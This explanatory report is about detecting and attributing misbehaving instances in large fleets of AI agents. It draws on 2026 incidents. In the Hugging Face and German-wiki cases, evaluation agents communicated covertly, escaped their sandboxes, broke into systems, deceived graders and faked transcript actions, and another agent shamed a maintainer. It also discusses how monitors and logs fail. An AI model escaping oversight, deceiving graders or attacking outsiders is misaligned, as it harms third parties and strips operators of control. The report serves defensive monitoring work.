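# Detecting a misbehaving AI agent in a large fleet of near-identical instances

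## What does it mean for one agent in a fleet of copies to misbehave?

An AI agent is a program that works through a task in many steps. A language model chooses each action, and other software carries it out. Companies often start a new copy of an agent for each customer or job, so thousands may be running at once. When one copy starts to leak data or sabotage its task, the company has to find it among others that have the same parts and instructions and behave in much the same way. Many of the methods an investigator might borrow come from older work on fake accounts and forged identities, which used similarity between accounts as a clue, but copies in a fleet are normally similar.

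### Model, harness, instance and fleet

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, divides an agent into a language model and the software around it. The model's responses depend on its weights, the numbers set during training. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory and a work loop. In this loop, the model plans a step, the harness turns the plan into an action such as running a command, and the result goes back to the model as new input. The report has a separate term, "scaffold", for the added tools and memory, but the two usually come as one package, so "harness" can cover both.

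An instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own context (the text the model is currently working from), memory, task and credentials. A fleet is all the instances of the same or nearly the same agent that one operator runs. For example, a company might run 100,000 instances of one coding agent, each working on a different customer's code. All have the same weights, tools and system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. Ten of them might be deviant, meaning that they act against the operator's instructions, for instance by copying customers' passwords to an outside server.

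It isn't obvious whether this company has 100,000 agents or one. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article, imagines a home assistant that spawns seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection, works with several other companies' models, and ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. The article proposes counting agents by goals, so that all the copies and models pursuing one coherent set of goals are one agent. On that view, an instance whose goals have been changed by hostile text is already a different agent from the other copies, even though their weights are identical. This may well be the right unit for assigning liability, but an operator cannot read goals off a list of running processes. Detection has to identify instances, because those are what the operator can log, stop and strip of credentials.

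### Five ways an instance comes to differ

An agent can be "deviant" for different reasons, and the cause determines what there is to detect. Each of the five causes below leaves a different part of the agent unchanged.

Hostile input is the case security researchers most often have in mind. *AgentShield* (2026), which describes a system for detecting agents that an attacker has compromised, makes the usual assumptions that the attacker can hide instructions in any data the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a transaction description, but cannot change the system prompt, the user's task or the agent's code. In the coding fleet, a comment in a customer's files could contain an instruction to send the agent's passwords elsewhere. The attack changes only the agent's context, not its weights, settings or credentials, and contexts already differ between instances. Otsuka, Toyoda and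 Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, locate most identity-related weaknesses at this level of prompts, credentials and tool access, where an attacker can do harm without changing the underlying model.

If the instance saves the hostile instruction to its memory, the effect outlasts the session. Even without an attacker, stored falsehoods can be hard to correct. Reid and colleagues describe an example from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people, and another agent created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents then spent four days looking for the list while humans kept telling them it did not exist.

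Somebody may also alter the instance itself, most easily through its settings. Canale and Soulis (2026) point out in *Detecting Shadow AI* that most agents let a user switch to another model provider by changing a single environment variable. A different model may then be choosing the actions, with the same harness, tools and task. Changing the weights takes more skill but can target a particular behaviour. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) adjusted the weights of two small language models so that outputs with a natural probability as low as one in a billion occurred often enough to measure, and they penalised the adjusted model for straying from the original. Their aim was to estimate risk, and some of their test events were harmless, such as the presence of particular words. Still, the method suggests that somebody could make a chosen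 rare action common while leaving much of a model's ordinary behaviour in place. A compromised instance is one that hostile input, poisoned memory or altered settings have caused to misbehave.

In the third case, nobody has interfered. A language model draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a set of probabilities, so the same instance can act differently when given the same input twice. Yang and colleagues fix the prompt and define the risk as the probability that the model's continuation contains a given event, such as a series of tool calls that deletes important data. They note that with a billion users running agents, even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times. Tests before release are a weak guide to such rare failures. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events developers never observed are likely to become prominent in deployment,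 and according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's simulations of deployment lose resolution once a behaviour is rare enough.

When an instance misbehaves because sampling produced a rare action, its weights, settings, input and credentials are unchanged, so the investigator has only the action and any surviving record of it. Shutting the instance down fixes very little, because the other 99,999 instances have the same small probability of taking that action in the same situation.

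An impostor is a different model or program that presents itself as a member of the fleet, usually with a member's credentials. How hard impersonation is depends on how the operator issues credentials. Otsuka and colleagues cite survey figures in which only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. If the whole fleet uses one key, an impostor needs to steal only that key, and the key does not show which holder used it. Arbel and colleagues include such an impostor in their story, an AI that calls itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", approves a network route with serious consequences, and has no owner who will come forward.

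The last kind is an extra instance that nobody authorised. It can have the right weights and settings and do ordinary work, but it should not be running. Reid and colleagues describe how this happens inside one company when an operator terminates a supervising agent but the sub-agents it had started keep running unseen. Their most extreme case is rogue replication, in which an agent copies itself, secures its own computing power and evades shutdown.

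Unauthorised instances are hard to identify from their behaviour. Canale and Soulis tried to find unapproved agents on a Windows computer, using twelve synthetic agents, three AI components and nine harmless workloads, with five repetitions. They argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that is not an AI model. Two rules based only on processes and connections wrongly flagged every twin in the test. Their detector, which also checks which service the program connects to, flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most runs. That check would not help the company with the coding fleet much, because an unauthorised copy of its agent would contact the same model service as the authorised ones. The company would need a reliable list of the instances that are supposed to exist.

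These kinds can overlap. An instance whose settings now point to a stranger's model is partly an impostor, and hostile text can lead an agent to start copies of itself.

### Why a Sybil attack is nearly the reverse

A social bot is a social network account run by software, often while passing for a person. A Sybil attack is a more general deception in which one party secretly runs many identities and presents them as independent. This threatens peer-to-peer networks, in which computers work together without a central server. These networks often give the same job to several machines so that a few bad ones cannot do much harm, but this protection fails if one party controls enough of the supposedly separate machines. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, the attack is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about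 how evenly resources are spread and how well the participants coordinate.

A Sybil attacker makes one party look like many independent ones, while a deviant instance looks like just another copy even though it is acting on an outsider's will, running an outsider's program, or simply taking a freak action. Investigators of fake accounts look for similarity, such as accounts that post the same phrases in the same minute, because independent people would not match so closely. In the coding fleet, all 100,000 instances match closely for good reason, so the clue is difference instead. A bot detector that looks for similarity could flag the entire fleet without making the ten deviant instances any easier to find.

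The operator of a fleet is a central authority, which Douceur's networks lacked. It starts the instances and can issue each one its own certificate. This helps against impostors and unlisted copies, but much less against a compromised instance, which holds a valid certificate. Otsuka and colleagues write that a credential for a running process "authenticates the container and not the content", so it gives no assurance about what the process will do next. An outsider who deals with agents from many companies faces this problem and the original Sybil problem too, because no common authority vouches for all the agents and a single company could pass off its fleet as a crowd of unrelated parties.

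### What near-identity gives and what it takes away

A smaller deviation can be meaningful among instances of one agent than among human users, because the instances differ only in task, context, memory and random sampling. Human users differ in temperament, schedule and skill, which a detector has to allow for. The natural comparison for an instance is with a peer group of instances that have comparable tasks. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) applies this idea to activations, the internal values a model computes as it processes text. The method builds a prototype from the activations of agents known to be normal and flags any agent whose activations are too far from it. If the agents work in rounds, the prototype can be updated with the activations of agents that passed as normal in the previous round.

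If a compromised agent goes undetected, that update makes its behavior part of the definition of normal. *When Agents Go Rogue* uses a momentum term to slow changes to the prototype and so limit this contamination. This is a sensible precaution, but it cannot correct a prototype that was wrong from the start.

A fleet can also misbehave from the start, because instances that share weights and instructions also share faults. This is called common-mode misbehaviour, and it does not make the faulty instances stand out from their peers. Many instances of one internal OpenAI model broke out of their test environments together in July 2026, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces part of the cause to training. If an update left 90,000 of the 100,000 coding agents with a habit of deleting failing tests instead of fixing the code, a comparison with peers would flag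 the 10,000 honest ones. If all 100,000 had the habit, it would find nothing. Comparison with peers works only if most of the peers behave, and it cannot check whether they do.

Whether misbehaving instances stand out from the fleet can depend on how many of them are exposed to the same cause. A poisoned web page produces ten outliers if ten instances read it, but may produce none if the whole fleet reads it as part of a routine task.

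Using another company's model as a judge helps less than one might hope. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance predicts. Reid and colleagues report that in Kim and colleagues' study of over 350 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. An outside judge therefore shares some of the fleet's blind spots, though presumably fewer than another copy of the same agent would.

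### Alarms and the evidence behind them

An alarm is true if the instance it names is deviant and false otherwise. The base rate is the share of instances that are deviant, which in this fleet is one in ten thousand. Precision is the share of alarms that are true. An engineer who receives an alarm can use precision to judge how likely it is to be real, but precision does not count deviant instances that set off no alarm. A low base rate lowers precision, because even a detector that seldom errs can raise more false alarms than true ones when almost every instance is behaving properly. Precision measured in a test therefore does not carry over to a fleet with a much lower base rate. Half of the 24 programs on Canale and Soulis's test bench were agents, which their detector was meant to find, so precision on that mixture would be a poor guide to precision in a fleet with ten deviant instances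 in 100,000.

An operator can draw on several kinds of evidence. Credentials, logs and transcripts can tie an action to the instance that took it. A transcript is the stored record of an instance's messages, tool calls and sometimes its reasoning. Statistical comparison measures how far one instance departs from its peer group. A behavioural fingerprint, a repeatable pattern in timing, actions or wording, may identify the model or program that produced it. Sybil defences use social graphs, which map who deals with whom, to separate honest members from forged ones. Messages between agents may show where a bad instruction entered and how it spread. Signals of coordination become useful once an investigator has a null model, a calculation of how often the same pattern would appear if the instances acted independently.

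## How were misbehaving agents found in the incidents of 2026?

The best documented cases of agents escaping their operator's control in 2026 come from OpenAI. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In September outside researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had also taken over a German wiki in the spring. Many instances took part each time, apparently all in training or evaluation, so these cases differ from that of one deviant instance hidden in a customer fleet. But the published record is detailed enough to work out who saw which signal, when, and how they interpreted it.

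### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI measures its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Each agent works in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could install software from Artifactory, OpenAI's internal package store, and many of them used the same credential to do so.

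According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents wrote their first stray file to this store on 20 April. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note there asking for a file it was missing. Other agents found such notes the next day and began adding their own, so agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart could now exchange messages. OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in 69 days after that first note, although people had received several signals in the meantime.

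| Date | Signal | Who saw it | What followed | Days since first note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | Training and evaluation continued | 14 |
| 27 June | A sweep of the internal network | On-call security staff | The evaluation continued | 46 |
| 5 July | An outage of Artifactory that began late on 4 July | Incident responders | OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory and resumed evaluations on 7 July | 54 |
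| 16 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure | Anyone who read it | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was safe | 65 |
| 19 July | Unusual use of Artifactory's credentials | Security staff | OpenAI stopped the evaluation | 68 |
| 20 July | Stolen credentials that both companies recognised | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI linked the two investigations | 69 |

The team that noticed something in late May had seen both the message board and the internet access, the two main elements of the later attack. But OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or what the messages between agents meant.

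The response to the alert of 27 June is harder to explain. A security tool had detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many machines on a network to see which services answer. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff still advised that the run could continue. They probably had an innocent explanation, since an evaluation of hacking ability is supposed to produce hacking. Eight days later, the leaders of the next response did not know about these findings.

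The outage was a side effect of the agents' heavy use of Artifactory. Responders then found an administrator account that nobody had authorised, along with other signs of a serious compromise. They treated the incident as a software security flaw. They removed the shared credential from new work, blocked the vulnerable function and reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker. The rebuild happened to erase the message board, but the same models went back to the same kind of task and had a new board within about a day of the restart.

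The agents first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. Hugging Face locked them out about two days later, on 13 July. Its monitoring worked much faster than OpenAI's. According to SecurityBrief UK, Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security records into routine and significant events, and it spotted the intrusion by correlating the significant ones. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole operation to an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI did not recognise its own agents from this description, and it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its data.

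By 19 July agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and at 12:03 UTC a monitoring tool flagged unusual calls made with Artifactory's identities. This alert finally led to a response, although it concerned a different problem. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents took control of an underlying machine and created another administrator account.

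The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the intrusion. It had also found OpenAI's Artifactory hostname and the same outside account in its own investigation. Neither company had been able to identify the culprit from its own records. OpenAI made the connection nine days after the first data theft and four days after Hugging Face publicly announced the intrusion.

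### What the transcripts contained

Much of the evidence was already in the agents' transcripts. OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors, which are models that check an agent's written reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. It used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but had not turned them on for these evaluations.

After the incident, OpenAI ran improved monitors over millions of past runs. In one training run that contributed to the main model involved, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but more serious kinds, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. Attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure also became more common. The agents often described all this openly in their reasoning, including when they planned to deceive an automated grader. These warning signs appeared during training, before the July evaluations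 began, and could have been found then.

OpenAI concludes that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI had tuned the monitors to recognise the kinds of behaviour that occurred in this incident, and they may do worse on unfamiliar behaviour. A page also helps only if staff respond to it properly, as the alert of 27 June had already shown. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Newer models' reasoning may also give the monitors less evidence of misbehaviour. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI's own tests found a substantial decline in how much its Astra model's reasoning reveals about possible misbehaviour.

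Outsiders have also seen some of these transcripts. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board. Roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files to that board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

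An operator's choice of comparison group affects whether misbehaving agents stand out. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If that means at least 20,000, the board's users were at most about 6% of the total, so an operator comparing all the instances might have noticed them. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, METR found that over 90% joined in. An operator comparing only the board's users would have found that the unusual agents were the ones that didn't join.

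The misbehaviour was also concentrated on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 198 of the 898 tasks, but OpenAI found that they accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part. An operator with limited attention could therefore have started by checking agents that had large budgets and were working on these unsolved tasks.

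Some agents refused to participate, and OpenAI quotes reasoning in which agents called the attack unethical. But Congressman Casar (2026) points out in a letter to OpenAI that no agent alerted a human. The refusals would have been valuable evidence if a monitor had been reading them, but operators evidently can't count on well-behaved instances to report the others.

Investigators could easily find the board's users once they knew where the board was. OpenAI found 1,196 of the transcripts with a simple text search for the board's location and the prefix that agents put on their messages. As a check, METR traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to their authors, and estimates that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of activity on the board. Nobody would have known to search for that text before the incident.

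Reading the transcripts was much harder, since many were millions of tokens long. METR delegated most of the analysis to instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. It made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators on purpose. About 7% of the transcripts also contained actions that agents had faked.

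OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which ran from 26 June to 13 July and left out both the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Casar objected to the narrow window and the supervised access. The investigation is good evidence of what the agents on the main board did that week in July, but it cannot establish how often similar things had happened before.

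### The wiki that outsiders found

The German case began at almost the same time. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) summarises the timeline that independent researchers reconstructed. Agents made test edits on one wiki on 11 May. On 24 May they started posting lists of links on another, DseWiki, a nearly dormant site for German-speaking programmers. A human moderator noticed nine days later, on 2 June, and began cleaning up.

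The moderator seems to have treated the posts as spam, which is what unwanted links on an old wiki usually are. The cleanup did not stop the agents, which made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June and created backup copies when they noticed pages disappearing. The activity suddenly stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

It is not clear when OpenAI found out, and the company has not given a date. According to Nolan, the researchers saw the activity stop after visits to the wiki from addresses tied to OpenAI, and they infer that employees discovered the agents and shut them down. If so, someone at the company knew about one improvised message board nearly three weeks before agents on another broke into Hugging Face. In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter cite two people familiar with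 the matter who said that officials had learned of it some weeks before September.

The public found out on 4 September, 94 days after the moderator's first cleanup, and only because the researchers had gone looking. After the Hugging Face attack, they wanted to know whether other agents had left traces on the open internet. They asked a language model, Kimi K3, what kinds of public site agents might be able to write to, searched those, and came across DseWiki in late August.

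There were several reasons to think that the edits came from OpenAI's agents. They were made at superhuman speed and dealt with the sort of technical questions found in AI evaluations. The editors called each other agents, and about half had names that hinted at OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Server logs pointed to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. None of this would be conclusive alone, because anyone can pick a name and Microsoft has many other customers. OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters reported it.

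Counting the agents was harder than recognising them. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-given names. But one instance can use several names and several instances can share one, so the number of names is not a count of instances. The researchers published their data, which has since let others analyse the coordination statistically.

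Within days, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had identified 12 websites besides the wiki with traces of similar agents, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who kept finding others. Public traces can evidently stay unnoticed for months on sites that few people visit, then turn up quickly once people know what to look for.

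### Incidents that users report themselves

When an agent does something alarming in ordinary use, people post screenshots. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) tried to build a detection system from these posts. They looked for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, and for related behaviour such as ignoring a direct instruction.

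The researchers collected about 3.4 million posts on X that mentioned AI along with some sign of misconduct or shock, and that included an image or a link to a conversation. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of them. A stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9, and 895 reached the threshold of 5. Merging duplicates left 698 incidents from the five months between October 2025 and March 2026. Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while the number of posts that passed the first filter grew only 1.7-fold.

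The scoring looks reasonable. On 52 test posts, the model agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. But some of the posts may be untrue, because screenshots can be faked and users can misread an ordinary error as deception. Nearly three quarters of the incidents had the lowest qualifying score, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility. Duplicates were also merged imperfectly, and all the posts came from one platform.

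For a fleet operator, the bigger problem is selection bias. An incident enters this dataset only if a user notices it, recognizes it as misconduct and posts about it, so the best-hidden cases are the least likely to appear. There is also no count of agents that ran without incident, so the figures can't give a base rate, and growth in the number of agents at work may explain part of the rise.

Still, the method's highest-scoring case was closer to a lone deviant instance than either of OpenAI's incidents. An agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and published a blog post shaming Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, after he rejected it. The agent's owner later released its system prompt, which contained no explicit instruction to do anything like this. No monitoring system was needed to find the agent, because Shambaugh wrote about the attack.

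### What gave the agents away

Nobody found any of these agents by comparing one instance with its peers. At OpenAI, staff looked into the port sweep and let the run continue, intervening only after a shared service was damaged. That outage came from the combined traffic of many agents, and the wiki filled up because agents made thousands of edits. In the coding fleet, by contrast, a single instance that leaks passwords would add almost no load to any system.

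Credentials are a more promising signal for such a fleet. The alert of 19 July was about unusual use of an identity, and a match between stolen credentials connected the two companies' investigations a day later. A single instance can set off such an alarm by using a credential that its task doesn't require.

Complaints from outsiders can also expose a single instance, as Shambaugh's did, but only if the harm reaches someone who notices it and can work out whose agent was responsible. Hugging Face noticed within days but still needed OpenAI's help to trace the agent.

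OpenAI could also stop the whole evaluation without identifying the misbehaving instances, and by 23 July it had reported shutting down all work on the family of models chiefly responsible. Most fleet operators would be reluctant to do the same, because a company with paying customers would have to switch off 100,000 agents to be sure of stopping ten. To be more selective, an operator has to know which instance took which action, and it can't tell that from a credential that many agents share, like the one for Artifactory.

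## Can an action be traced to one instance?

An operator can trace an action to one instance only if that instance used its own credentials. If a coding agent that leaks passwords shares its key with 999 others, the operator can't tell from the log which of the thousand leaked them, and cancelling the key stops them all.

Attribution also has to come before detection, because most ways of spotting a deviant instance start from a record of what each instance did. Suppose each of the thousand agents normally opens one password file a day, and one of them opens 50. If they share an account, the daily total rises from 1,000 to 1,049, which is easy to miss, whereas separate accounts would show that one agent opened 50 times as many files as any other. Timing, network addresses or behaviour can sometimes narrow down which instance acted on a shared account, but the answer is still a guess.

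Fully tracing an action requires a separate credential for each instance, a link between that credential and one running process, a trustworthy record of tool calls, and a link to a responsible person.

### A credential for each instance

As Otsuka and colleagues point out, an agent's "identity" can mean its model, its configuration, its running process or the authority delegated to it. The coding agents share a model and configuration, so the operator has to identify the running process.

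A credential for one instance is typically a certificate with a matching secret key. When the instance contacts a service, it signs a fresh piece of data with the key, and the service checks the signature against the certificate. This proves only that the caller has the key. Anyone who copies the key can act under the instance's name from another computer.

A cloned credential can mislead an investigator more than a shared one. If a thousand instances share a key, the operator knows that any of them could be responsible, but a cloned key makes the log point to one innocent instance. Certificates that expire within an hour limit how long a thief can use them. The operator can also check whether a credential is in use in two places at once, though this fails if the instance it was issued to has already finished its work.

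Otsuka and colleagues argue that nobody can enforce an instance's uniqueness without tying the instance to hardware, because anyone who has the weights can run many copies at once. One way to tie it to hardware is to keep its secret key in a chip that signs data but never releases the key, so a thief can sign only through that machine. Two copies of an agent on the same machine might still both use the chip, so the signature identifies the machine more reliably than the instance.

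### From the credential to a running process

The operator also needs to know that the right program received the credential. SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running software, has an issuing authority check properties of a process before giving it a short-lived certificate. Thousands of copies can get certificates this way without anyone registering each by hand. Of the ten standards, regulations and guidelines that Otsuka and colleagues rate, they consider only one entry, SPIFFE and its companion standard WIMSE, ready for production. SPIFFE establishes only identity, so the operator needs another system to decide what each process may do.

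One process may run several instances, each working on a separate customer task with its own context and memory. These instances would all share the process's certificate, so the operator has to add an identifier for each task and include it in every log entry.

Some systems also require attestation, in which a process proves that it is running the expected code. This can expose an impostor that runs a different program. But the check may not cover settings, such as the environment variable that selects the model provider, and it doesn't cover what the agent has read since it started.

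A valid credential therefore doesn't show that an instance still follows its principal, the person or organisation it is supposed to act for. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), published by ASD's ACSC, Australia's national cyber security centre, with five partner agencies, gives a hypothetical example. A company lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it broad access to finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. The log entries look legitimate because a trusted agent did make the changes. An investigator could later use the entries to identify the right instance, but the entries alone would not raise an alarm.

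### A record of tool calls

The next requirement is a record of what the instance did with its credential. If the instance signs each tool call, anyone can later check that the holder of its key made the call and that nobody has changed the entry. Numbering the entries in sequence makes gaps visible. However, a signature can't show that the entry is true, because an agent that can use the signing key freely can sign a false account of its own actions.

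It is safer to have the tool, or a gateway in front of it, write its own log entry. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reported findings from an "internal investigation" it said it had carried out with its search agent. The trace, a step-by-step record of what the software executed, contained no such search. An investigator with only the agent's account would have believed that the search took place. METR encountered a similar problem at OpenAI, where some transcripts contained faked actions.

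The record should also include which process answered each call. In many multi-agent systems, the software identifies an agent only by its place in the workflow, so it accepts a reply from any process in that place. If the software retries a failed call, a different process could answer. Bappy and colleagues call this silent agent substitution. They examined 147 traces of agents working on two sets of test tasks, and in 45 of those traces, agents retried a failed tool call without checking that the retry reached the same endpoint.

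These 45 traces show a missing check, but there is no evidence that an impostor answered any retry. Many of the cases may not involve a second agent, since the software-repair tasks used a single agent that called tools. A change of process would not be suspicious in itself, because a retry in a large fleet may well go to another healthy copy. The operator needs to know which copy answered and whether it was authorised to do so.

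To test how an attacker could exploit this gap, the researchers built a workflow of ten agents and replaced some of them with hostile ones. Other agents accepted and passed on the hostile content in 76–78% of attempts, depending on the model. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the paper ranks prompt injection as the most effective of its four attacks but reports the lowest success rates for it. Agents that reviewed the work filtered out some of the planted content, so replacing agents reduced the accuracy of the final answers less than the other attacks did.

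Mutual authentication, in which both sides of a connection present certificates, would close this gap. ASD's ACSC recommends it for all calls between agents and from agents to services.

### The person behind the instance

An operator who finds the instance will usually want to know who set it to work. One common approach uses OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a person give software limited access to an account without sharing a password. The software receives a token that specifies what it may do, and the token can also record who is acting and for whom.

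Tracing an action to one instance becomes difficult when agents start other agents. An engineer might ask a coding agent to fix a fault, and that agent might start a second to run tests, which starts a third to install missing software. Each agent should receive no more authority than the one that started it, and the last agent's token should lead back to the engineer. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles a single handover of authority well, but that no standard in use can verify a longer chain. If the third agent uses the first agent's token, the log attributes the third agent's actions to the first.

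Even an unbroken chain proves only that the engineer authorised work within certain limits. The engineer may have asked for a repair without knowing that an agent three steps away was reading passwords. The chain may therefore be enough to decide whom to contact without establishing who is to blame.

One person can also own many agents. In early 2026, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had roughly 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. Counting each registration as an independent participant would have greatly overestimated the number of parties involved. Registrations aren't a count of running instances either, because an account can be idle and one program can operate several accounts.

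A wrong count distorts the base rate. If a fleet's register lists 100,000 agents but only 20,000 are running, ten deviant instances are one in 2,000, not one in 10,000. Leaving running agents off the register may be more dangerous, since they may be unmonitored. ASD's ACSC advises operators to keep a trusted register, compare it regularly with the agents that are running, and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't on it. This would catch an unauthorised copy with a new key, but not one with a key cloned from a listed agent.

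### When the log itself fails

Tracing an action to one instance depends on a log that may be incomplete. OpenAI gives customers of its developer platform an audit log of administrative events, such as the creation of access keys and service accounts. In November 2025, OpenAI split a large service into smaller ones, one of which lacked a setting needed to publish these events. The platform kept working, but events from the parts that had moved to that service no longer reached the log.

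OpenAI didn't notice for about three months. A separate fault had disrupted log monitoring, and the company had no alarm for a drop in the number of entries. It opened an incident on 19 February 2026, after customers reported the problem, and deployed a fix in a little over two hours.

OpenAI began reconstructing many of the missing events from other stored data, but the field that recorded who was responsible is permanently lost. This field contained the user or service account and, for actions in a browser session, details such as the network address. An investigator might therefore learn that somebody created a key in December, but not who did. For some kinds of change, OpenAI could recover only the latest one. It suggested that customers consult their own identity and change records, which would help only those who had kept them.

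OpenAI has since added an alarm for unexpected drops in each type of event. The alarm should catch a similar failure, but it would probably miss a single instance that stops reporting. In the coding fleet, losing one agent's events would reduce the total by a thousandth of one percent. To find it, an operator would have to check each instance separately, for example by looking for gaps in its numbered entries or comparing them with the records of the tools it called.

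A person or an agent can also delete log entries. ASD's ACSC describes a hypothetical agent that installs security updates and has permission to change files across a company's computers. An insider asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. Agents have also tried to alter the logs of their own actions. Operators should therefore keep logs on a separate system where agents cannot change or delete them, and have the tools or gateways send entries there directly.

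### What governments have asked for

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the six-agency guidance on 1 May. It wrote the guidance with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. In October, after the summer's escapes from test environments, NIST (the US standards institute), NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices. The October document uses "super intelligence", the US government's current term, for what most people call AI.

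| Subject | Guidance of May 2026 | Practices of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Separate keys or certificates for each agent, a register of agents, and proof that each is running unmodified code | Access only to what the task requires, and single-use infrastructure where possible |
| Logging | Logs that agents can't write to, and human approval before anyone deletes audit records | Collection, retention and analysis of evidence |
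| Detection | Rules or baselines of normal behaviour, and several independent monitors that check one another | Monitoring for unexpected activity, checks on the monitors themselves, and a monitored gateway for network access |

The May guidance is much closer to what a fleet operator needs to trace an action. But it is a long, unprioritised list, and it doesn't say how far an agent has to depart from its baseline before anyone should act. It also warns that an impostor with a trusted identity can evade detection tools tuned to normal behaviour. Its most cautious advice is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, and a company that followed it would not give 100,000 agents access to its customers' passwords.

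The October practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that deploy them. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed. This excludes cases where an agent obeys hostile text, because the agent is then following an attacker's instructions. The distinction may make sense for planning, but an operator who has just received an alarm often won't know whether the agent had read hostile text, and needs the same logs and the same means of stopping the agent in either case.

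NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend a channel through which outsiders can report incidents. The German wiki's moderator could have used one, having found the agents' posts months before the public learned whose they were. According to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, the agencies warn companies against relying only on other AI systems to monitor their agents. Johnson also reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading companies rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because there is too much data for people to read.

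NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (November 2026), a notice about a meeting of more than 400 participants, includes monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for further work.

### The cost to privacy

Better attribution means keeping more information about people. ASD's ACSC wants operators to monitor users' prompts and agents' memory, internal reasoning and actions. In the coding fleet, these records would contain customers' private code and sometimes their passwords. Linking the records to a responsible person would also give an employer a detailed history of each engineer's requests. An attacker who broke into the log store could get all of this at once.

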